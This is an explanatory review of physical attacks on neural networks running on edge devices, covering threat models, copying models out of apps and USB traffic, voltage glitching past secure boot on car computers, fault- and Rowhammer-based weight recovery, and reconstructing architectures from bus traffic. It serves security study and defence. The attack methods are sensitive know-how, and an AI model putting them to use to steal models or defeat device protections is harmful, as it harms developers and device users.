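# Security of neural networks on edge devices when an attacker has physical access

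## What changes when the attacker holds the device that runs the model?

An edge device runs a neural network locally, outside a guarded data centre. Examples include phones that transcribe speech, cameras that recognise faces and drones that steer themselves. Their security falls between two older fields. Machine-learning security has mostly dealt with poisoned training data and misleading inputs, and embedded security with firmware, cryptographic keys and communication protocols. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither is enough, because a device may still expose the model's numbers while it computes with them, even if the manufacturer has encrypted the model in storage and the device checks its authenticity at start-up. An attacker with physical access can measure the device during that computation.

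### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. It works in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a number of its own, adds up the products, adds one further number (the bias) and applies a simple function f to the total:

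y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias, though "weights" in general use usually includes the biases too. The function f is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, a bias of 0.1, and inputs 2, 1 and 3. The running total goes from 1 to 0 to 0.75, adding the bias makes it 0.85, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. If the bias were −1, the total would be −0.25 and the neuron would output zero.

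Many physical attacks target these running totals. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write them as zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢxᵢ + zᵢ, starting from zero. Each step brings one more weight into the total, and the power a chip draws depends slightly on the values it handles. An attacker who knows xᵢ can guess values for wᵢ, predict the signal each would produce, and keep the one that best fits the measurements.

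In a fully connected layer, every neuron has a weight for every number in the previous layer. A convolutional layer, the standard kind for images, slides a small grid of weights (a kernel) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 kernel on a grey-scale image has nine weights, which the chip reuses at every position, however large the image is. A network's architecture is its layers and their types, sizes and connections. Training adjusts the weights on many examples until the outputs are right, and usually happens once, on large machines. Edge devices mostly do inference, which means running the finished network on a new input.

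The format in which weights are stored matters more here than in most discussions of neural networks. Floating-point formats store a sign, an exponent and a limited number of fraction bits, so most values are only approximate. In the 16-bit format, for example, 0.1 is stored as 0.0999755859375. Many small devices use 8-bit integers instead, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes "binarised" networks, whose single-bit weights give up some accuracy to save storage and computation. An attacker who recovers weights by guessing has two possible bit patterns to consider for a single-bit weight, 256 for an 8-bit weight and 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) observes that the format can also make the copy on the device differ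 from the developer's original. This is rarely a drawback for an attacker, since other units of the same product run the same version as the device.

### Why models leave the data centre, and who ends up holding them

*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) gives four reasons for running inference locally: privacy, power, latency and throughput. The law may bar a hospital from sending patient data elsewhere. A self-driving car cannot wait for a distant server or rely on a connection that might drop. The power argument is less clear-cut than the others, because in one experiment the survey cites, running the first few layers on the device and the rest in the cloud used the least power.

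Much larger models have since moved onto devices for the same reasons. The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google, Apple and Qualcomm put dedicated neural-network hardware into phone chips, and that Google's Gemma 4 family includes two versions built for phones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that local models in vehicles detect pedestrians, count passengers and sense road damage.

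Edge deployment puts a valuable model into the hands of people its developer has never met. A competitor can buy the device in a shop, thieves and repair technicians can get hold of it, and an army that brings down a drone gets the model that was flying it. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, gives the example of a hospital employee who attaches an electromagnetic probe to a portable ultrasound machine and measures the chip to steal its model. These people differ less in skill than in how long they have the device and whether anyone expects it back. The hospital employee has to leave the ultrasound machine working, while a competitor can ruin a dozen units.

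According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), cameras, drones, vehicles and sensors are often within physical reach, and many are cheap designs with minimal protection against tampering.

### The choices that make up a threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, can do and already knows. Two papers in this field with nearly the same title can assume very different attackers, so it helps to consider these three assumptions separately.

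An attacker may want the model's architecture, its weights, the user's data, or control over what the device does. The victim depends on the target. When the target is the weights, the victim is the developer, and the attacker may well be the device's lawful owner. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the victim is the user. A publicly available language model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and the secret is what the user asks and what the model answers. An attacker who wants control may force wrong answers or stop the device from working, for instance so that a smart camera raises no alarm.

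Distance comes in degrees. Isakov and colleagues order them by invasiveness:

- the ordinary interface, meaning the sensors or the network connection;
- software side channels, such as the time a reply takes;
- physical side channels, such as power use or radiation, which need a probe nearby;
- probing the exposed wires between chips on the circuit board;
- invasive work on the chip itself, with its packaging removed.

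Invasive attacks need a specialised laboratory, often destroy the device and may use up several. Oesch and colleagues group attackers into four profiles: query access, control of the software, capture of the device, and laboratory access. They add that these profiles are not strictly ranked. Software alone can trigger some hardware faults, and a person holding a device does not automatically control its trusted execution environment (a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from everything else).

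The term "physical proximity" can understate the access an attack requires. Alhalawani and colleagues assume an attacker who only needs to be near the device, but in their experiment the probe sat against the underside of the circuit board, directly over the processor. That setup rules out a stranger sitting nearby and much better fits someone who can open the device and work on it undisturbed for a few hours.

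Attacks can also be passive or active. A passive attacker only observes the device while it works normally, while an active one disturbs it, for example with a voltage drop or a laser pulse. Passive attacks are harder to notice afterwards. Méndez Real and Salvador count an attacker who feeds in chosen images as passive, because querying a network with any image is normal, authorised use. As an example of an active attack, Isakov and colleagues describe an experiment called DeepLaser, in which researchers removed a chip's packaging and used a laser to flip bits in the network's last layer, so that it misclassified its input.

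An attacker may not know the model's inputs, may know them, or may choose them. This matters because the formula for the running total uses both wᵢ and xᵢ, so the attacker can't predict anything from a guess about wᵢ without knowing xᵢ. Horváth and colleagues therefore list known input values among the requirements for weight recovery. An attacker who owns a camera can choose its inputs by pointing it at anything, but one who has hidden a probe in someone else's camera has to find out by other means what it filmed. When the input is itself the secret, the attacker does not know it at the start.

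Many attacks use a profiling device, a second device identical to the target and under the attacker's full control. The attacker runs networks with known weights on it, records the signals to learn how that type of hardware leaks, and uses this knowledge to attack the target. *Guess My Weight* (2026) recovers a weight in this way. An attacker can get a profiling device for a consumer product by buying a second unit, but one for a military drone may be harder to obtain than anything else the attack requires.

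Weight-recovery attacks require knowledge of the model's architecture, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Every such attack that Horváth and colleagues survey either extracts the architecture first or assumes it is known, because an attacker cannot predict a weighted sum without knowing which numbers go into it. The assumption is often fair, because many products use published architectures with little change. Their survey also lists the condition that the target hardware has no countermeasures, which makes it harder to generalise from the results.

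A complete threat model combines all of these. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) gives a typical example. The attacker has physical access, stays passive, may choose inputs, knows neither the architecture nor the weights, and wants an identical clone of the model. The chip's packaging stays closed, and the attacker cannot dump the memory. The last condition matters because an attacker who could read the memory would not need to take measurements. Oesch and colleagues would also include the attacker's budget, which covers the number of queries or recordings, the time and equipment available, and the number of captured devices.

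### The attacker who can only send queries

An attacker who holds the device is usually compared with one who reaches a model over the internet, sends inputs and reads the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the latter a black-box attack, meaning the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond what its interface returns. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data, and NIST calls the range in between gray-box. By these definitions, someone who has extracted a complete model from a phone is a gray-box attacker, because the training data stayed with the developer. Writers on edge security generally use "white-box" for anyone who has the architecture and the weights. This looser usage does little harm, since the architecture and weights are what an attacker needs to compute misleading inputs.

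An attacker who can only query a model can still collect many inputs and answers and train a new network, called a surrogate model, to imitate it. The hidden model's architecture is hard to infer this way, because two quite different architectures may answer most queries alike. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier query-based search that took 40 days of computing on a graphics processor to find a simple seven-layer architecture, although the searchers already knew the number and types of the layers.

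Another, more mathematical method looks for inputs at which a single ReLU neuron switches between zero and a positive value, then works out the weights from those points. Qaiss and colleagues consider it unusable against the networks they study because it relies on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on fairly small or simple networks. Theirs are larger convolutional networks that compute in 16 bits.

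An attacker with physical access can also obtain the model's intermediate values, which no interface returns. They can still query the model, and can do so offline, where the developer cannot limit or log the queries.

### What counts as a copy

Model extraction means reconstructing a hidden model, and attackers differ in how good a reconstruction they need. *SNIFF* (2020), which describes an active attack that uses faults, distinguishes four standards for the copy. Exact extraction yields the same architecture and weights. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every input, though its weights may differ. Fidelity measures how closely the copy's answers agree with the original's on some range of inputs, and task accuracy measures only how often the copy's answers are correct.

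For many types of network, exact extraction is impossible through queries alone. One reason is that different weights can produce the same outputs. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weights and bias are doubled and the next layer's weights on its output are halved, the network's output stays the same for every input. An attacker who holds the device might still be able to distinguish the two versions by measuring values inside the chip.

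*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) connects a copied model's accuracy with theft and its fidelity to the original with reconnaissance. A thief who wants to sell a working product can use a copy that corrects some of the original's mistakes, but an attacker who wants to fool the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

Fooling a network means finding an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, put the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, which in simplified form reads:

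find the δ that minimises L(M(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, δ is the change to it, M is the model in the attacker's possession, and y is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from y, and ε caps the size of the change. With the weights, finding δ is routine. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the loss, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from many queries, or compute it on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to work on another.

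### One device opened, all the others attacked

In 2019 Hu and colleagues described a threat that sets edge devices apart, which they called "Hack-one, Attack-All-Others". They warn that an attacker with physical access to one device can extract its model and use the result to help "unlock many other devices sharing the same neural network model".

"Network" in that phrase means the neural network, so the other devices need not be on the same Wi-Fi, or online at all. Two drones that have never communicated share a network in this sense if both contain the same trained model. Attacks through the communications link are a separate, serious problem. In 2021, as Oesch and colleagues recount, weak passwords and poor network controls at the security-camera company Verkada let intruders into 150,000 live cameras without having to open any of them.

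An attacker has little reason to spend weeks in a laboratory extracting a model that runs on only one doorbell camera. The work makes more sense when the manufacturer has installed the same model in every unit, because the attacker only has to extract it once.

How well an attack carries over to other devices depends on what the attacker extracts from the first one. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who passively watches the memory addresses and other traffic between the chips. This attacker learns the architecture but must still train a substitute model with its own weights. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a "cross-node attack", in which the attacker unpacks a phone app with off-the-shelf tools and obtains both the architecture and the weights. Since the other phones run the identical model, the success of an adversarial example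 computed on the stolen copy no longer depends on how similar two separately trained models are.

Even then, the attacker has to get the altered input to the other device, for instance by placing an object where its camera will film it. Physical access to the first device does not give the attacker a way to do this.

The main families of attack make the following typical assumptions, with individual experiments departing from them in places.

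| Attack family | What the attacker seeks | How near | Passive or active | Inputs | Profiling device | Architecture known beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Weights or a surrogate | Ordinary interface | Passive | Chosen | No | Sometimes |
| Copying the stored model | Whole model | App package, storage, memory or debug port | Direct read-out | Not needed | No | No |
| Fault injection | Weights, wrong answers or a way past software protection | From software control to an exposed chip | Active | Often chosen | Varies | Varies |
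| Watching memory and connecting buses | Architecture | Opened case, wires between chips | Passive | May be unknown | Usually | No |
| Reading structure from power or electromagnetic signals | Architecture | Probe at the device or its power supply | Passive | Often known | Usually | No |
| Correlation power analysis | Weights | Probe at the chip or its power supply | Passive | Known or chosen | Helpful | Yes |
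| Profiled weight recovery | Weights | Probe at the chip or its power supply | Passive | Usually known | Yes | Usually |
| Reading the user's data | Inputs or outputs | Probe at the chip or its power supply | Passive | Unknown, since they are the secret | Usually | Often |
| Adversarial examples against other devices | Wrong answers | Any way to present an input | No disturbance of the hardware | Chosen | No, the captured model takes its place | Yes, from the captured device |

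## Can the model simply be copied out, or the device forced to release it?

On many devices, the weights are stored in a readable file. Copying that file is the easiest attack, and it gives the attacker both the architecture and the exact weights.

### From storage to the accelerator

A device has to move the weights several times before it can compute with them. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay) describes the route for NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source design for an accelerator (a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks). The developer compiles the trained network into a single file and puts it on the device. When the device needs the network, one driver loads the file into main memory and another schedules the layers on the accelerator, which fetches what it needs from memory.

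The developer can encrypt the model file in storage, but the accelerator needs unencrypted weights to compute with. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) judge them far from practical for real applications in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*. The device therefore has to decrypt the weights, and how exposed they are depends heavily on where it does so. Samsung's Knox, for example, ships models encrypted and decrypts them into the device's memory when inference starts. From then on, the unencrypted weights are in the memory chips and cross the wires between those chips and the processor.

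An attacker who controls the software can read that memory. An attacker with probes on the circuit board can run a single inference and record the model as it moves from memory to the chip, which Isakov and colleagues call a simple attack. They suggest keeping the weights encrypted in memory as well and decrypting them only inside the chip, if the device has the power to spare.

Memory chips also keep their contents for a short while after losing power, and for longer when they are cold. A cold-boot attack exploits this by chilling the chips and reading out their contents. In 2019 Isakov and colleagues expected such attacks to work against neural networks but had found no example. Gupta and colleagues report that Won and colleagues later recovered a model by freezing the memory of a Raspberry Pi that used an Intel accelerator, but that the method does not carry over easily to other platforms.

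### A model recorded from a USB cable

When the accelerator is a separate part, the weights have to cross a connector to reach it. In *Side-Channel Attacks against Neural Network Hardware Accelerators*, a master's thesis at the University of Lübeck, Treff (2021) studied the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, which plugs into a small computer's USB port and runs networks for it. Treff assumed that the attacker can place a recording device between the computer and the stick, and can make the computer reload the model, for instance by restarting it.

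Intel's software converts the network into one block of binary data and sends it to the stick in a single burst. Treff worked out the format from published source code and reverse engineering. The block contains a description of each processing stage, followed by all the weights and biases as raw numbers. A script then rebuilt a working model from the recording.

The test model was a small classifier of handwritten digits. Treff ran the original and the copy on all 70,000 images of a standard collection, and their classifications differed on only one, a badly written 9. The original classified it as a 4, with 49.95% confidence against 48.41% for a 9. Treff attributes the difference to rounding in the 16-bit format.

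The thesis calls the recovery perfect, which is nearly true for the weights. The rebuilt structure was equivalent to the original but not identical, because Intel's software had converted some layers to another form before sending them. Treff also fully reconstructed only selected, smaller networks. A larger model would need more work on the format, but its weights would still be sent over the same cable.

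Encrypting the file would not have helped, because the model still had to travel to the stick unencrypted. Intel's documentation advised developers to encrypt models in transit between devices and decrypt them just before loading, and it offered no way to load an encrypted model onto the stick. Larger machines have the same weakness. Treff describes an attack called Hermes, in which Zhu and colleagues recorded the unencrypted traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card and rebuilt the whole model from it.

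### How often apps leave their models unprotected

Most figures on unprotected models come from phone apps, because researchers can download and unpack thousands of apps. Nobody has a comparable count for cameras or drones.

Nayan and colleagues collected about 210,000 Android apps dating from 2020 onwards and found some 16,500 models in them, of which about 3,000 were distinct. An existing tool extracted 48.81% of all the models in plain form, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones, so the models that many apps share are protected less often than the rest. Some of those shared models are probably public ones that nobody needs to steal, so the lower figure seems the better guide to how much private work is exposed. A third is still a lot, and the share rose over the four years they covered.

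Older work by Sun and colleagues found much the same. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites it as finding that 41% of the apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Nayan and colleagues, who also cite it, report that the share ranged from 34% to 76% across three app stores.

The newest measurement concerns the models that Apple builds into its operating systems to filter text messages, listen for the wake word and rank suggestions. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 model files and found readable weights in 368. Much of this work required no phone, since Apple distributes its system images publicly and the researchers could unpack them on a computer. For the rest, they used an unlocked iPhone X and a jailbroken virtual device (one with Apple's restrictions removed).

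The 368 files certainly expose weights, but that count includes the same model several times where Apple ships it on several products. The automatic test for plain numbers also accepts a block in which every value is identical, and 43 of the 281 blocks of weights passed only for that reason. The remaining 769 files are not necessarily encrypted. The researchers found no encryption they recognised in any of the file formats, and they used format-specific tools to read some of the blocks that had failed the automatic test.

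### From a copied file to a working model

A copied file may still need work before it is useful, as *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) shows. SafetyCore is a Google service on Android phones that detects nudity in pictures so that the messaging app can blur them. On a Pixel 6, the researchers, who work at the company Skyld AI, found the service's model stored in plain form among its downloaded files. They identified it by a standard marker of the file format.

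The weights were 8-bit integers, and the file was in a format meant only for inference, which does not let an attacker compute gradients. Neither was a serious obstacle. The file stores a scale s and a zero point z along with the integers, and each original weight is approximately

w ≈ s · (q − z)

where q is the stored integer. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 3, a stored 53 stands for a weight of about 1. An existing tool applied this formula to the whole model and converted it to a format that supports gradients. Guyomard and colleagues saw no significant difference between the behaviour of the original and that of the converted copy.

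A copied model is not always usable right away. Agyemang and colleagues had to write their own conversion tools to run 155 of Apple's compiled models in ordinary desktop software. They recovered the network for the filter that sorts US English text messages, but none of their recovered files contained the component that turns text into the numbers the network takes as input. Nayan and colleagues similarly note that someone who steals a complete model from an app may not know what its inputs and outputs mean.

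### Taking an encrypted model from memory

Encryption stops someone who only unpacks the app from copying the model, but it does much less against someone who runs the app on a phone they control, because the app has to decrypt the model to use it. Guyomard and colleagues explain that an attacker with full privileges on the phone can intercept the model when the app passes it to the inference software. Most of this software is open source, so the place to intercept the model is not hard to find. *TZ-LLM* (2025) raises the same concern about on-phone language models, which may have cost millions of dollars to develop and which a user can reach by jailbreaking the phone.

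It is unclear how well this works in practice. *NeuroDeX* reports that Sun and colleagues could extract the models from 66% of the apps that protected them. When *THEMIS* (2025) tested their approach on several encrypted models in real apps, the approach failed on nearly half. Some of the extracted models lacked the information needed to run them. In other cases, the app used an unfamiliar decryption function, so the model never entered the memory that the tool was monitoring.

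Nayan and colleagues did even worse, recovering no complete, usable model from the ten encrypted models they chose at random. Several of the obstacles were unrelated to cryptography. Some apps required a phone number from a particular country, and banking apps required a local bank account to start the relevant function. The tool also had difficulty identifying where a model began and ended in memory.

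These results are largely compatible. They measure how well a general-purpose tool works across many apps, and such a tool becomes less effective as developers change formats. A competitor who wants one particular model can open the bank account and work on the decryption function for a month. Huang and colleagues are right that theft remains "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and frameworks, but this mainly makes it harder to steal models in bulk. In all these cases, the attacker also owns the phone. Extracting a model from somebody else's phone while they use it is considerably harder.

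### Making a processor skip a check

Cars and many embedded devices do not let their owner install arbitrary software, so an attacker can't run a tool that reads the memory. The main obstacle is secure boot. When the device starts, a small program built permanently into the chip checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each check compares a signature or a fingerprint (a hash) with the expected value and halts the start-up if they differ.

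An attacker who cannot forge the signature can try to disrupt the check by briefly lowering the processor's supply voltage. Without enough voltage, the circuits may not finish a step correctly, and the processor may compute a wrong value or skip an instruction. If it skips the instruction that would have halted the start-up, it runs the attacker's program as though the check had succeeded. The attacker may need many attempts to hit the right moment, but can restart the device as often as necessary.

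The equipment is inexpensive. *SNIFF*, which surveys methods for causing faults, notes that voltage faults are too imprecise to change a chosen piece of data. People normally use them to divert a program from its normal execution, which is enough to defeat a check.

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in its Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz in its entertainment system. The chip contained a hidden start-up program that the manufacturer used for testing and had disabled in the products it shipped. The researchers used a voltage fault to switch it back on. They could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they extracted the start-up program and the decryption keys for later stages of the start-up. They warn that someone could build a small implant into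 a device to repeat the attack during normal operation. They do not report extracting a neural network from the chip.

Later Autopilot computers use chips that Tesla designed, and these failed in a similar way. In 2023 a team announced in the conference programme of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, that it had gained full control of Autopilot through a voltage fault. It had obtained program code, user data and a key, unique to each computer, that Autopilot uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The team said it was concerned about access to evidence, because the protection that keeps competitors away from the models also keeps crash investigators away from camera recordings.

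In the talk *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues repeated the attack on the next generation of the hardware and found no new countermeasures. They used a fault to defeat the first check, in which the chip compares the fingerprint of a root certificate with a permanently stored value. Once the chip had accepted their own certificate, every later check accepted software they had signed themselves. On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206, and an attacker needs only one success.

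They did not necessarily get the model too, because Tesla protects the weights a second time. The car downloads the weights in encrypted form, and once decrypted they never leave the neural-network processor's protected memory. However, the decryption key passes in readable form through the memory of another processor on the same chip, and Kühnapfel and colleagues list it among the things an attacker can extract. The chip's own root keys appear to be safe.

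Someone with both the key and the encrypted file should be able to decrypt the weights away from the car, and the researchers say their attack threatens Tesla's weights in particular. But neither their slides nor the published summaries of the two earlier attacks show an extracted model. All three attacks demonstrate control over the computer that handles the model. On a device that keeps unencrypted weights in ordinary storage or memory, that control would give the attacker the model. On the newest Tesla hardware, the attacker would also have to decrypt the weights, which the researchers consider possible but have not shown.

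### Reading weights through faults

An attacker can also use faults to recover weights without access to files or memory. They disturb one weight at a time and observe the effect on the network's output.

*SNIFF* does this by flipping signs. It applies to a common kind of product in which the developer takes a public network, keeps its layers and trains only a new last layer. The attacker can compute everything up to that last layer from the public version, and so knows the values x that enter it. Suppose the layer's outputs are probabilities, as is usual for a classifier. The logarithm of the ratio between two of them, ln(p₁/p₂), then equals the difference between the two neurons' totals. If a fault reverses the sign of a single product w·x in the first neuron, that neuron's total falls by 2·w·x, and so

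w = (R − R′) / 2x

where R is the logarithm before the fault and R′ the logarithm after it. If x is 2 and the logarithm falls from 1.5 to −0.5, the weight is 0.5. One fault gives one weight, so a last layer with 500 inputs and 10 outputs takes 5,000 faults, and the biases need one more each.

In simulation, *SNIFF* recovered the last layer with an error below 10⁻¹³. That precision depends on 64-bit arithmetic and unrounded outputs. Rounded scores would make the recovery less accurate, and a device that returned only the winning label would give the attacker no ratio to work with. The attack also does not cover networks whose earlier layers are secret.

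*Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on all the layers of a model running on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in household appliances and sensors. Microcontrollers usually store the model in their own flash memory. The method comes from attacks on encryption and relies on a fault that can turn a 0 into a 1 but leaves a 1 unchanged. The attacker applies this fault to one bit of a weight and runs the network. If the output changes, the bit must have been 0. If it stays the same, the bit was probably 1, and the fault was "safe".

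This is only probable, because many changes to a single weight have no visible effect. Rounding hides the effect, especially on a device that computes entirely in 8 bits and reports its scores as whole numbers from 0 to 127. Hector and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm to evolve inputs from random noise, keeping those that made the faults easiest to see. With about 1,500 such inputs, they recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits of the 89,440 weights in a small image classifier.

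The most significant bit of an 8-bit weight gives only its sign, but this narrows the range of possible values. Hector and colleagues used the recovered bits to constrain the training of a surrogate model. With 8% of the original training data, the surrogate came close to the victim model's accuracy and matched its predictions on most inputs. The attacker must also know the architecture beforehand and have a profiling device.

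Hector and colleagues simulated the faults in software, but other experiments provide evidence that an attacker could cause them in a real chip. *Single-bit Laser Fault Model in NOR Flash Memories* describes using a laser to set single bits in flash memories from two manufacturers, without damaging the stored contents, and using these faults to attack the encryption standard AES. Hector and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the laser set the bit every time and the attacker could choose any one of the 32 bits in the value being read.

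Both halves of the attack are therefore plausible, but it would take a long time. A bit that is already 1 never changes the output, so the attacker has to try every input before giving up on that bit. If half of the 89,440 sign bits are 1, the attacker needs roughly 67 million inferences, each with its own laser pulse. At ten a second, this would take about eleven weeks for a network that is tiny by current standards. The same technique is much more practical against AES because an AES key has at most 256 bits.

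On computers with ordinary memory chips, software alone can flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. The DeepSteal attack used Rowhammer to recover the most significant bits of a model's weights on a desktop processor. Hector and colleagues point out that the attack cannot work on microcontrollers that keep the model in flash. Nayan and colleagues tried to run DeepSteal on models from real apps but could not, because its code supported only four outdated architectures. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (2024) assumes that in practical settings such methods leave some bits unknown.

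### When there is a reason to measure

Measuring a chip's power use or radiation takes skill, equipment and often weeks of work. An attacker who wants the weights has reason to do it only when easier methods fail because the file is encrypted, the unencrypted weights never appear in a memory or on a wire the attacker can reach, and secure boot can't be bypassed. A microcontroller comes close to meeting these conditions if its manufacturer has blocked read-out of the internal flash, since the model then never leaves the chip. Tesla's design would also come close if the decryption key were as well protected as the weights.

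Measurement also suits an attacker who wants the user's data, or one who has to leave the device working, like the hospital employee with the ultrasound machine.

Measurement does not overcome every obstacle either. A probe would also have failed on the banking apps where Nayan and colleagues failed, because there is nothing to record until the model runs.

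## What does traffic on memory and connecting buses reveal?

A bus is a set of wires that carries data between chips, and researchers call recording its traffic bus snooping. If a device keeps its model encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor, an attacker who records the traffic cannot read the data. But the order and size of the processor's memory requests still depend on the network's architecture.

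### What encryption leaves visible

To read from memory, a processor sends an address over one group of wires, along with a command that distinguishes reads from writes. The memory chip returns the contents over another group. Ordinary memory chips cannot decrypt an address, so the processor has to send it in readable form. Anyone who records the address wires gets the time, address and type of each request, and can count the requests to find out how much data the processor read and wrote. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, exploited these readable addresses to attack Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment that encrypts its data before storing them in memory.

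Such a list is easy to interpret for most neural networks, because they perform the same steps in the same order whatever the input. Each layer reads its weights and the previous layer's output, then writes its own output. Isakov and colleagues point out that layers also differ in how heavily they use memory, which helps an attacker see where one layer ends and the next begins. If a recording is noisy, the attacker can run the network again and average the recordings.

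The encrypted contents can also leak some information. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current trusted execution environments use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted block until the key changes. An observer can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it and, if only a few values are possible, work out which encrypted block stands for which value. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this to extract cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD server processors.

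They did not attack a neural network, and weights would be a much harder target for this method. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so an attacker would have to guess sixteen 8-bit weights at once, with 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and would do better to start with the addresses.

### From GPU operations to a list of layers

Hu and colleagues developed a method for reconstructing a network's architecture from only the addresses, volumes and timing of bus traffic. They published it again in 2020 under the name DeepSniffer. Their target is a computer with a separate graphics processor (GPU) that has its own memory. They said most partly automated cars of the time used this layout. The main processor and the GPU communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for graphics cards. The attacker taps both PCIe and the GPU's memory bus, but cannot read the data on either and does not know what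 family of networks the device runs.

A GPU runs a network as a long series of short programs, or operations. Messages on the PCIe connection mark when each operation starts and finishes, so the attacker can divide the memory traffic between them. For each operation, the attacker then calculates six numbers:

- how long it took;
- how much data it read;
- how much data it wrote;
- the ratio of data read to data written;
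- the ratio of its input to its output, counting as input whatever the previous operation wrote;
- how many operations back it reaches for data that it needs.

Operations do not correspond one-to-one with layers. A single convolutional layer can take more than ten operations, and a typical network takes between 65 and 1,500. Nvidia's software library also has seven ways of computing a convolution and selects one while the network is running. Some operations from different layers look almost the same on the bus. When Hu and colleagues classified each operation using only its own measurements, they got about 30% wrong.

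Speech recognition has a similar problem. A single slice of sound is often ambiguous, but the recogniser can use the patterns in which sounds and words tend to follow each other. The order of layers in a neural network also follows patterns. A convolution is often followed by batch normalisation, which rescales the values, and then by a ReLU. A fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution, because two linear steps in a row achieve little.

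Hu and colleagues therefore trained a small speech-recognition model on sequences of operations. For each operation, the model estimates the probability of seven kinds of layer: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling (which shrinks an image by summarising neighbouring values), addition and concatenation. A decoding step then searches for the most probable overall sequence. It might label three operations as convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU, even if the second would have been hard to identify alone.

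The researchers collected the training data by running 8,500 randomly generated networks on their own GPU, which served as the profiling device. They did not need the victim's weights or training data.

### How often the list is wrong

Hu and colleagues measured the layer error rate, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the predicted layer sequence into the true one, divided by the length of the true sequence. The rate was 0.020 for VGG16, a plain chain of layers. It rose to 0.068 for ResNet152, a much deeper network with shortcuts between layers, and to 0.132 for NASNet, whose complicated structure came from an automated search.

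An error rate of 0.068 is good, but in a sequence of 500 layers it would mean about 34 mistakes. How much they matter depends on which layers are wrong. In a worked example with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet152, the predicted sequence left out one batch normalisation and added one ReLU. Neither kind of layer changes the amount of data, so these mistakes did not affect the later calculation of sizes, but a missing convolution would have done more damage.

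Knowing which layers follow each other was most useful for complicated networks. Without it, the error rate rose from 0.18 on simple chains to 0.5 on networks with more complex connections. With it, the rate rose only from 0.065 to 0.104.

Hu and colleagues also added random errors to the volumes of data read and written. The error rate on their randomly generated test networks was 0.08 with 5% noise, 0.09 with 10% and 0.16 with 30%, so an attacker can evidently tolerate fairly poor measurements of volume. The test did not include other faults that a real probe might have, such as losing part of the recording or missing the message that marks the start of an operation.

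### Finding the connections

Hu and colleagues work out how a network's layers connect by looking for addresses that the GPU writes first and reads later. A list of layers does not show these connections, because a layer in a ResNet, for example, can pass its output both to the next layer and to one further along.

During inference, the GPU reads the weights and the input image but doesn't write to them. The only data it writes and then reads back are the layers' outputs. So if the third layer writes to an address and the seventh later reads from it, the seventh layer takes input from the third.

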